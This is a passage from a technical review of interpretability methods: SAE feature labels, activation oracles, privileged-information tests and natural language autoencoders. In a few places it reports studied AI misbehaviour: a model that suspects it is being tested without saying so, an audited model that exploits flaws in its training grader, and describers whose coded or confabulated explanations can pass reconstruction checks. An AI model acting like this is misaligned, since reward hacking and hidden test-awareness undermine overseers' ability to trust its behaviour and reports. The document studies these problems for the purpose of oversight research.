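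Labels were also poor at distinguishing between features. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to fit each of the labels of five coffee-related features in layer 18. The intended feature had the strongest response for only two of the five lists, after adjusting for differences in scale. One feature, labeled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", didn't activate on "coffee" alone but activated after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison".

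The researchers present these cases as examples, and many of their steering results are single continuations with a fixed random seed. The examples show that such errors occur, but not how often. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, report that 38% of descriptions from a standard activation-based pipeline failed, and list misidentified output features as one of four causes.

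### Effects that change with context

A feature can have a strong effect without promoting the same words each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent these effects are in layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. In each context where a feature was active, they removed it and recorded the change in every token's logit, Δ. They then compared the changes from every pair of contexts *a* and *b*:

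consistency = average over pairs of (Δₐ · Δ_b) / (‖Δₐ‖ ‖Δ_b‖)

A score of 1 means that removing the feature always shifts the logits in the same direction. If the shifts in two of three contexts have the same direction and the third is unrelated to both, the score is 1/3. When the shifts didn't share one direction, further tests checked for other patterns, such as shifts that varied along only a few dimensions.

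Hoang and colleagues distinguished "value-like" features, which carry stable information such as the country a city is in, from "pointer-like" features, which support an operation such as finding an earlier occurrence of a sequence and copying the word that followed it. They expected value-like features to have consistent effects, and the effects of pointer-like features to vary because the right word is different in every prompt. They selected value-like features with a test of factual recall, and pointer-like features for being active throughout four tasks: copying, matching words to labels, applying rules about invented words, and translation.

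| Features | Number tested | One direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse or undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14.0%) | 6,620 (85.8%) |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36.3%) | 718 (61.5%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30.3%) | 1,211 (69.2%) |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 (1.3%) | 233 (97.5%) |

The three SAEs differ in how they keep most activations at zero. Another 26 value-like features had other patterns. The pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task it appears in.

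Almost no feature of either kind had a single consistent direction. The main difference was that value-like effects more often varied along only a few dimensions. But "value-like" is a loose category, because the selection method picked 12,900 of the ReLU SAE's roughly 65,000 features for a single fact about cities, and many of those probably have little to do with countries.

The model clearly uses pointer-like features, even though it's hard to name what they promote. Removing nine of them from the TopK SAE's reconstruction at the final position of the prompt reduced accuracy on the label-matching task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features reduced it only to 93.6% on average.

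A feature can have a useful description despite a low consistency score, because the score includes every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a feature raises the logit of "war" by 2 in each of two contexts, but also shifts 10,000 other logits by 0.05 in ways that are unrelated between the contexts. The shared part contributes 4 to the squared length of each change, and the rest contributes 25, so the similarity is 4/29, or 0.14. A describer that saw the top tokens would still correctly write "war" both times. Repeating the analysis with only the largest logit changes would show how often this happens.

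### Two parts, conditions or no description

The simplest remedy is to describe a component's inputs and effects separately. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues pooled the evidence from excerpts and token lists, they asked the describer for one or two sentences on what triggers the feature and what it then does. They allowed the describer to connect the two only if they were related. For the business feature, a good answer would be "activates on business competition and promotes words about war". They also had a language model merge the finished descriptions into a single summary, but these summaries did worse on both tests.

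A two-part description takes more work to produce, and most users need only one part. Someone who wants to steer a model needs to know the effect and the strength at which it appears, but could skip the search for activating text. The strength matters because steering the same feature harder can change the model's voice or make it repeat itself. Someone who wants to monitor a model needs to know what activates the feature. If they used the business feature to detect military planning because its label was "war", they would get alerts about takeovers and miss reports from a battlefield. A catalogue should keep the two parts in separate fields, so that users can search for features that detect war without also finding those that promote it.

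Some features need a description with conditions. For example, "promotes whichever word followed this sequence last time" would describe a copying feature more accurately than any list of words. Conditional descriptions can help with monitoring. Ronge and colleagues found a feature that activates on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", and a label that stated this condition would prevent false alarms. They are less useful for steering, because the user has to know whether a prompt meets the condition, and adding a fixed vector may not let the user choose which word the model copies. Hoang and colleagues suggest that steering operations like copying may require interventions that adapt to the prompt.

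Conditions also need more testing, because a describer can explain away any failed prediction by adding another exception. Each condition needs to be tested on examples that weren't used to write the description.

The remaining option is to report that no single description fits. This matters relatively little to a user who wants to steer, because a feature without a recognisable effect is a poor choice for steering anyway. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, even a low cut-off of 0.01 on the output score removed about 60% of features. A missing description matters more for monitoring, because features with no nameable effect can still be essential to a task, as the label-matching experiment showed. Others, like the one for "primary", are good detectors despite having little effect of their own. For those features, it would be better to leave only the output half of the description blank.

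## Descriptions that come from the describer's own knowledge

Suppose a target model processes "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a describer given the resulting vectors reports that the speaker comes from Pakistan. A correct answer could have three sources. The vectors might contain a fact that the target model learned about this person, which would be privileged information. They might contain only the name, which anyone could read in the input text. Or the describer might have supplied the country because it associates such names with Pakistan. The last two can easily combine, and an accuracy score counts the answer as correct in every case.

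A describer that relies on its own beliefs may describe an ordinary target model quite well, but it will miss an unusual model's false belief or hidden objective. A description would be most useful in those cases.

### Answering without the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods of describing activations. Patchscopes inserts one token's vector into a model that has not been fine-tuned for the task. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the vectors of all the tokens into a model fine-tuned to answer questions about them. Earlier work had evaluated both methods on factual questions. For example, the target model is given a passage that mentions a country, and the describer must name that country's currency.

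Li and colleagues added a simple baseline, in which an ordinary copy of the model received the passage and the question as text, with no activations. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Fact to name | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 31% | 82% |
| A food's country | 45% | 21% | 58% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 41% | 59% |
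| An athlete's sport | 84% | 73% | 76% |
| A product's company | 67% | 32% | 67% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 28% | 43% |
| Average | 64% | 38% | 64% |

For Ministral-8B, the averages were 61%, 27% and 68%. Patchscopes is also unstable. Running the same Llama jobs in a different order raised its average from 38% to 49%, still well below the baseline.

LIT must have used the activations, because its question has a placeholder instead of the country's name. When Ministral was used to read Llama's vectors through LIT, it got at most 20% right on any task, although it could answer most of the questions from the text. The benchmark can't show whether the vectors supplied anything beyond the text. LIT beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin on both athlete tasks, but an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which penalises an ordinary chat model for long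 introductions.

The wording of the question can also supply an answer. In one example, the passage was about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and LIT named the New Zealand dollar under two of the neutral wordings. When the question included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, LIT's answer agreed. A milder suggestion, that it might be the forint, did not have this effect.

### Rebuilding the input text

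A describer receives only vectors, whereas the text-only baseline was given the passage itself. To test whether the vectors contain enough of the passage, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct the input text from layer 15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset. With the vectors of all the tokens, the models reproduced the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap. With only one token's vector, they kept the structure but changed the details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

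An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. It got 64% right on average when the text came from all the vectors, the same as LIT. When the text came from one vector, it averaged about 31% with the better of the two rebuilding models, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. This comparison favours Patchscopes because it inserts the vector into each of the model's 32 layers in turn and is marked correct if any output contains the answer. With a single insertion layer, Patchscopes averaged below 10%.

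In this explanation, which researchers call text inversion, the describer recovers the input text from the vectors and then answers as any reader of the text would. The experiment shows that a describer could work this way, but not that it does, because the vectors might contain both the text and the target's own conclusions.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of the released Qwen3 oracles to text inversion, since most of their training consisted of predicting tokens near an activation. A longer blog post, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives an example of a description that included the describer's own knowledge. The target was counting the ways to arrange some plates. The oracle correctly mentioned arrangements, but then brought up the letters in "BANANA", which were unrelated to the problem. Counting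 the arrangements of those letters is a common textbook exercise, so the oracle had probably recognised the type of problem and added a familiar example.

Oracles can answer some questions better than a reader of the text can. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with the vectors of the last 50 tokens, higher than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text. It scored 1.26 with only the last token's vector. This is some evidence of privileged information, though the oracle had extra training in answering questions and the text-only model didn't.

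### Invented people

A cleaner test needs facts that the target was trained on and the describer wasn't. Li and colleagues built one called PersonaQA. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and fine-tuned target models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The describer then received the target's activations on "My name is" followed by the person's name.

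The facts come in three versions. In the original version, they fit what the name suggests, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version uses invented names and answers, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria, who plays Zephyrball.

With Llama, LIT's accuracy on country was 72% for the original facts, 3% for the shuffled ones and 0% for the fantasy ones. With Ministral it went from 100% to 1% to 0%. Li and colleagues also scored the descriptions of the shuffled Llama target against the original facts, which that target had not been taught:

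| Attribute | Original target, original answers | Shuffled target, shuffled answers | Shuffled target, original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 94% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 17% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Music genre | 33% | 6% | 49% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 36% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 42% |

Although the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, the describer still tended to give the country his name suggests. It did so more often for the target with shuffled countries (94%) than for the one that had learned the expected countries (72%), a difference that can't be explained by what the targets had learned.

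Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled facts, with 24% for sports and 27% for board games. To check whether this was luck, Li and colleagues prompted an ordinary Llama model as many times as Patchscopes produces outputs, without any activations, and again gave credit if any answer was correct. It scored 19% on both. Patchscopes probably got most of its score from having many attempts at a short list of common answers.

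These failures don't show that a describer would ignore a fact clearly present in the vectors. The fantasy target correctly completed 86% of sentences about its people's countries, but "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't call for a country, and the model may not have retrieved one by the layers Li and colleagues examined. The fantasy version is also especially hard because the describer would have to spell out words it has never seen. The shuffled version avoids that difficulty, so its results are more informative. They at least show that when the describer can't find a fact, it gives a stereotype without warning.

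### A describer that knows more than the target

In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained a describer on facts about an enlarged set of fantasy people, then used it to interpret activations from an ordinary Llama model that had no information about them. A faithful describer should have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that the descriptions came from the describer's own knowledge.

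These scores need a comparison with chance, because the enlarged set had at most ten possible answers per attribute. If there were ten equally common answers, a describer that had merely learned the list would be right 10% of the time. With *k* independent guesses, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.9*ᵏ*

This is 27% for three guesses and 52% for seven. Patchscopes has 32 outputs per vector, and its scores are about what we would expect if those outputs amounted to between three and seven different guesses. LIT has only one attempt and averaged 27%, which is more than the 10% expected from guessing each answer equally often. But if some answers were more common than others, a describer could beat 10% by favouring them.

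The describer also seems to have recalled few facts about individual people. Before its LIT training, it could name the favourite sport of 97% of the people it was trained on, but only 26% when reading the target's activations. It may have failed to recover the names from the vectors. The answers still came from the describer, because the target had never seen these invented words. The experiment is good evidence that a describer can produce answers its target doesn't have, but weaker evidence that it recalls specific facts.

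Li and colleagues also tested the same kind of describer on a target that did know the fantasy facts. LIT averaged 24% when the target knew them and 27% when it didn't, and Patchscopes averaged 35% and 37%. Guessing would raise both figures in each pair equally, so the target's knowledge seems to have made no difference.

The activations may have contained little for the describer to read in either case. A probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, averaged only 25% on the target that had learned the facts. It was trained on just 160 people, with 4,096 numbers per vector, so it could have missed facts that were present. Without a working probe, we can't tell whether a describer failed because of its own limits or because the vectors lacked the information.

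### Signs of privileged information

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people and got more encouraging results. They trained their oracles only on the original models, not on the copies trained on the new facts. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and it reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Each answer often applied to only three to five people, so always giving the same answer would usually score 5% or less. The oracles therefore seem to have extracted information that only the target contained.

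The oracles still got most answers wrong, which may partly reflect how the targets stored the facts. The targets answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. The oracles for Llama and Qwen outperformed their targets on the yes-or-no questions. Running the same oracle on the original model, which never learned the facts, would be a useful control because any correct answers there would have to be guesses.

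Li and colleagues also found a small sign of privileged information in late layers. They gave a target that had learned the shuffled facts a list of someone's attributes, ending with "Their name is". A describer that had learned only the original facts gave part of the right name 3% of the time from layer 20 and 14% from layers 30 and 31, but never the full name. Li and colleagues point out that the two models share most of their weights, so inserting a late vector at the same depth mostly continues the target's own prediction of the next word. If so, the describer was outputting the target's next word, which is privileged information but can also be obtained by running the target.

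### When a describer stays silent

A describer can also leave out something the vectors contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. They then trained a new oracle on each copy's activations. They expected the oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be best at finding "leaf".

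For models trained only on the hinting game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret word did worst, at 35%. Probes could still find the missing word inside the oracle, so the information was there but didn't reach the answer. One possible reason is that the secret word, "leaf", was present in every training example, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to treat it as background.

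A describer's general habits can also hide information, so its failure to mention something is weak evidence that it isn't there. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" by default. On one test of whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

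### Does a model describe itself best?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* argues most directly that a describer can benefit from access to the target's internals. It tests the "privileged access hypothesis" that a model can be trained to explain its own computations more accurately than another model can.

The main experiment is about components. The researchers fine-tuned several models to write the catalogue label of an SAE feature in Llama-3.1-8B from the feature's vector, then tested them on 1,550 new features. A judge rated how closely each description matched the label. The researchers also computed simulator scores for features, for whole activation states and for the differences between pairs of states. All scores are out of 100:

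| Describer | Match with label | Simulator, features | Simulator, whole states | Simulator, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random start | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned start | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
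| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Catalogue label | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

Text inversion can't explain these results, because a feature's vector comes with no input text. The trained describers also did more than look up a similar feature, since lookup alone would have scored 58.5. The target model described its own features better than either Qwen3-8B or the 70B model, which has nearly nine times as many parameters.

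### Self-access or a shared vector space

The two rows for Llama-3.1-70B suggest a simpler reason for the advantage. Its vectors have more dimensions than the target's, so the researchers had to add a matrix that converts the target's vectors to the right size. They started one version with a random matrix and the other with a matrix they had already trained on ordinary text to make the target's activations resemble the 70B model's own. The rest of the training was the same.

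That alignment closed more than four-fifths of the gap on matching labels, over half on whole states and about two-fifths on differences. On the simulator test for features, the aligned 70B model did as well as the target. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from using the same directions for the same meanings. If the describer and the target use the same direction for "war", the describer has little to learn; otherwise it has to learn a translation from labelled examples.

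Other results fit this explanation. Llama-3-8B, a separate model whose activations are almost identical in direction to the target's, described the target's features just as well. With only 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final label score and Qwen reached 35% of its own, as we would expect if Qwen first had to learn a translation. However, a model's own copy is not always its best describer. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-tuned variant scored 57.1 on matching labels, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5.

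The remaining gap may be due to self-access, or only to a single matrix being an imperfect translation. To find out, one could apply the same random rotation to every feature vector before giving it to the target's own copy. Rotation keeps all the information but removes the shared directions. If the copy then did no better than Qwen, a shared vector space would be enough to explain its advantage.

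The same work also tested descriptions of effects, which are closer to claims about outputs. The describer had to predict how the target's answer would change if researchers patched in a vector from another prompt. Qwen3-8B was exactly right about its own changes 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B predicting Qwen's changes. But Qwen still scored 59.9% when it was trained and tested without seeing the inserted vector, so more than half of its lead over Llama didn't depend on reading the vector. That part of the lead may come from Qwen being good at predicting its own answers.

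The describer's own knowledge about the target is real and could be useful, but it makes the source of a description harder to identify. When the describer is a copy of the target, the two share nearly all their beliefs, so a description based on the describer's beliefs will usually fit the target too.

### Machine-written labels

The feature experiment used Neuronpedia's machine-written labels for training. A describer trained on these labels also learns the label-writer's habits and mistakes, and repeating them raises its label score.

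The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and blamed the describer alone in only about 27% of cases. In 43.5% the catalogue label was vague or wrong, in 11% the judge had made a mistake, and in the rest the feature activated too rarely to describe well. One feature activated on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its catalogue label was about computational and algorithmic processes, but the trained describer correctly wrote about comparisons and contrasts. He et al. found a similar error in another feature's label, which was about third-person singular verbs and which they call plausible but spurious.

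The simulator score is a better guide here because it uses real activations. The target's descriptions of itself scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned from (45.1 against 43.3), so the describer had learned more than the label-writer's mistakes. However, both the labels and the simulator concern what activates a feature. Except for the patching experiment, the results provide little evidence about whether a model has an advantage in describing a component's effects.

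### Describers that read token lists or steered text

Most output-based describers read token lists or steered texts instead of vectors, so the error rates above don't directly apply to them. They can learn about the component only from this evidence, which a person can also read.

Such a describer needs its own knowledge to recognize, for example, that "war", "battle" and "troops" belong together. But that knowledge can also lead it to infer a pattern that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose a feature promotes "Paris", "Cairo", "Madrid" and "Lyon". A describer could easily write "capital cities", because three of the four are capitals and the category is familiar. If the feature promotes large cities in general, the description would be wrong, but a judge might still match it to steered text that mentions Paris.

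The prompts used for steering can mislead a describer in a way that resembles text inversion. If half of the prompts ask for a story, the steered texts will contain characters and plots whatever the feature does. A describer that sees only those texts may attribute the storytelling to the feature. Showing it unsteered answers to the same prompts makes this mistake less likely.

Another risk is that an agent recognises a published circuit and remembers its explanation, as Claude could with the indirect-object circuit. This is less likely for a random SAE feature, although public catalogues of such features could end up in a describer's training data.

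### Controls for a careful study

All of these problems require the same kind of test, which is to change where the answer could come from and see whether the description changes too. Four controls cover the main possibilities.

| Control | Describer that reads vectors | Describer that reads tokens or steered text |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Give it the input text and the question without the vectors | Give it the instructions and unsteered answers to the same prompts |
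| Shuffled evidence | Insert random vectors, or vectors from unrelated inputs | Mix tokens or texts from many components |
| Swapped component | Insert another component's vector and keep the rest of the prompt | Supply another component's tokens or texts and keep the rest of the prompt |
| Facts only the target knows | Fine-tune the target on new facts | Train an unusual association into the target and describe a component that carries it |

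A text-only baseline takes little compute. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares methods that detect false answers from a model's internal states with a detector that uses only the words of the answers. Scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. If a method scores less than 0.05 above the text-only detector, surface differences in the text are enough to explain its success.

Beating the baseline doesn't prove that a describer has access to privileged information. On the original PersonaQA facts, Ministral named the right country 3% of the time from the text and 100% of the time with LIT, but with shuffled facts LIT scored 1%. The ordinary Ministral model had mostly refused to answer or run past the 20-token limit, while LIT had learned to give a short guess. A fair baseline needs the same fine-tuning, answer format and number of attempts as the describer.

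Testing a describer with shuffled evidence shows its default answers, but the test can miss a describer that takes only the general topic from the evidence and invents the details.

Swapping components detects invented details better, especially when the components are similar. Suppose 50% of descriptions pass an output test, but 35% still pass when the describer works from a similar component's evidence. Then only the 15-point difference depends on having the right component. Bersia and Gaintseva swapped the describer's training target instead, which showed that the oracle's blind spot was specific to one word.

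Facts that only the target has learned provide the strongest evidence, because neither the text nor the describer can supply them. Researchers should first confirm with a probe or an intervention that the fact is present in the evidence given to the describer, or a failure will be hard to interpret. They should also run the describer on a version of the target that hasn't learned the fact, to measure how often it guesses correctly. To find suitable facts, Li and colleagues suggest using events that happened after the describer's training data ends, or collecting questions that the target and the describer answer differently. If the describer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, its own knowledge can't explain the switch.

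## Whether rebuilding an activation from its description shows the description is true

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is an attempt to check descriptions of activations while training the model that writes them. That model, the describer, turns an activation into English text, and a second model, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

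An NLA describes the whole residual stream at one token of one text, not a fixed component. Researchers could still judge a feature's description in the same way, by rebuilding the feature's vector from it. NLAs may also be able to describe such vectors. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's released NLAs sums and differences of activations, which the NLAs had not been trained on. For word analogies such as "king − man + woman", 80–87% of descriptions named the expected word when the activations came from the words themselves, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The vector a component adds to the residual stream is also a difference, between the stream with the component and without it. However, a single component's vector may look much less like a complete state than these combinations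 did.

### How the training works

Both models start as copies of the target model. The describer receives an activation *h* in place of a word's vector and writes a text *z*. The reconstructor *R* reads *z* and outputs a vector, and training reduces the average error:

error = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation:

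FVE = 1 − error / error of guessing the average

When both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.8 gives an error of 0.4. If the activations average to zero, guessing the average gives an error of 1, so the FVE is 0.6. Anthropic's NLAs reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They prompted Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage, giving it the text but no activations. This stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used a penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the describer's writing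 close to that of the fine-tuned model.

### What the descriptions found

In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, and rebuilt vectors from the original and edited descriptions. They added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as they had predicted.

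In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

The team also looked for signs that the model suspected a test even when its output didn't mention one. They sampled 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated such a suspicion. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's output never expressed any suspicion. Because one description is enough to flag a transcript, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged if 0.1% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test. But the same rule flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

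In an auditing exercise, agents with an NLA but without the audited model's training data discovered that the model was exploiting known flaws in the system that had graded it during training. This NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its describer had also learned about those flaws. The result shows that an NLA can help with auditing, but the describer could have supplied some of the answer from its own knowledge.

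Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that NLAs often invent details. They recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming findings with other methods. They also note that the describer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

Some evidence suggests that descriptions contain information a model can't easily report from the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 prompt wordings, Qwen guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But a fine-tuned copy of Qwen wrote the descriptions, so its extra training may have contributed to the improvement.

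### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and accuracy separately. One judge saw only the description and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense. It also had to pick the text's real continuation from ten options. Another judge split the description into claims and checked each against the source. These are the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models:

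| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Right continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be useful even if most of its claims are wrong, because wrong details often fit the right theme. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was revealing someone's real name, but the names it gave, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell", were wrong. A reader could still use the description to choose the right continuation from ten options without knowing the real name.

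A claim that the source text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. If the description of the couplet had called it a poem about a rabbit, a judge who saw only the first line would have found no support for the claim, even though the model was apparently planning to write about one. A description might also correctly repeat a name from the text that the activation at that token no longer contains. Lek and colleagues excluded claims about future text and hidden computation, so their figures don't show how often such claims are wrong.

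Even so, most of the unsupported claims are probably not true of the activation. When a description gives the wrong name for someone named in the text, the name looks much more like a guess than something the activation encodes. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, also found that probes recovered specific facts from activations about a third as accurately as general meaning. If the activation contains the theme but not the name, a describer that writes specific sentences has to get the name from somewhere else.

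### More training, more confabulation

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models with Anthropic's method. As reconstruction improved, the judge got better at using a text's description to tell it from a closely related text. But the descriptions also contained more unsupported claims and more writing defects. An index combining these two problems correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Two quantities that both rise during training can easily correlate this strongly, so these results don't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

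The gain in usefulness is also smaller than it first appears. The researchers compared the judge's answers given the right description with its answers given a wrong one, written for a similar text. Most of the improvement came from the wrong description becoming more misleading. With the right description, the judge's typical probability for the correct answer rose from about 60–67% to 68–82% (guessing would give 50%).

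For Anthropic's Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The difference could come from the models, the judges or the method of counting claims. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate in either case.

More training can also remove useful information from descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, every score improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that facts more useful for rebuilding the vector may displace facts useful to an auditor.

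### Starting from implausible descriptions

If training for reconstruction strongly favoured true descriptions, the describer's initial descriptions shouldn't matter much. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites an experiment in which researchers started an NLA from implausible descriptions. This NLA reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, but only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. Lek and colleagues note that the normal NLA's claims also became less plausible during training.

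Training does discourage some faults, such as repeating a stock phrase in every description, which takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. But it does little to correct a false claim that varies with the activation, because such a claim can help the reconstructor as much as a true one. The describer's first guesses therefore seem to matter most for these claims, which are also the most likely to mislead a reader.

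The experiment assessed plausibility against the text, so it has the same limitation as the source-support test. But two NLAs that describe the same activations so differently can't both be accurate, even though their reconstruction scores barely differ.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough information to find the right activation. A simple codebook shows the problem. Suppose there are only three activations, and one describer labels them honestly while another follows a secret code:

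| What the model is reading | Honest description | Coded description |
|---|---|---|
| A trade dispute | "trade" | "funeral" |
| A recipe | "cooking" | "trade" |
| An obituary | "funeral" | "cooking" |

A reconstructor that knows the code turns "funeral" into the trade activation and gets the same score as the honest pair. Yet all the coded descriptions are false. In general, let *D* be the honest describer, *R* its reconstructor and *π* a rule that swaps each text for another. The coded pair writes *π*(*D*(*h*)) and undoes the swap before rebuilding:

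*R*(*π*⁻¹(*π*(*D*(*h*)))) = *R*(*D*(*h*))

The two sides are always equal, so no reconstruction score can distinguish the pairs. Denamganaï proved this for any consistent relabelling of the texts.

A real NLA is unlikely to swap its whole vocabulary, because it starts from ordinary English and the training penalty keeps it close to that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the reconstruction score. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but weaker evidence against one that depends on meaning, since translating a false claim preserves its meaning.

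A more realistic failure is a description that mixes true and false statements. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. The second part, about what the state does, could be wrong without lowering the score. In component descriptions, the first part corresponds to an input claim and the second to an output claim, so a good reconstruction could leave the output claim untested.

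### Do true statements help more?

The main evidence against this argument comes from Anthropic's own claim-deletion test, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed one claim at a time from descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. Removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones, so the score does seem to depend to some extent on whether the claims are true. However, the trend was noisy, and they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

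Šekrst and Geld reply that closeness to the right topic explains the result just as well as truth does. Removing a false but relevant claim hurt reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. If a text is about Korean historical records, a false claim that it names a particular Korean chronicle still helps the reconstructor. True claims may help more because they tend to be closest to the topic. The test also covered only claims about the input text, so it doesn't show whether true claims about what the model is doing help reconstruction more than false ones.

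Dingeto's flip test supports their reply. It replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA. Whole descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 flips lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share is probably higher, because a related control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test were equally insensitive, the true share would still be only about 8%. Reconstruction seems to depend mostly on a description's gist, so most details could be false without lowering the score much.

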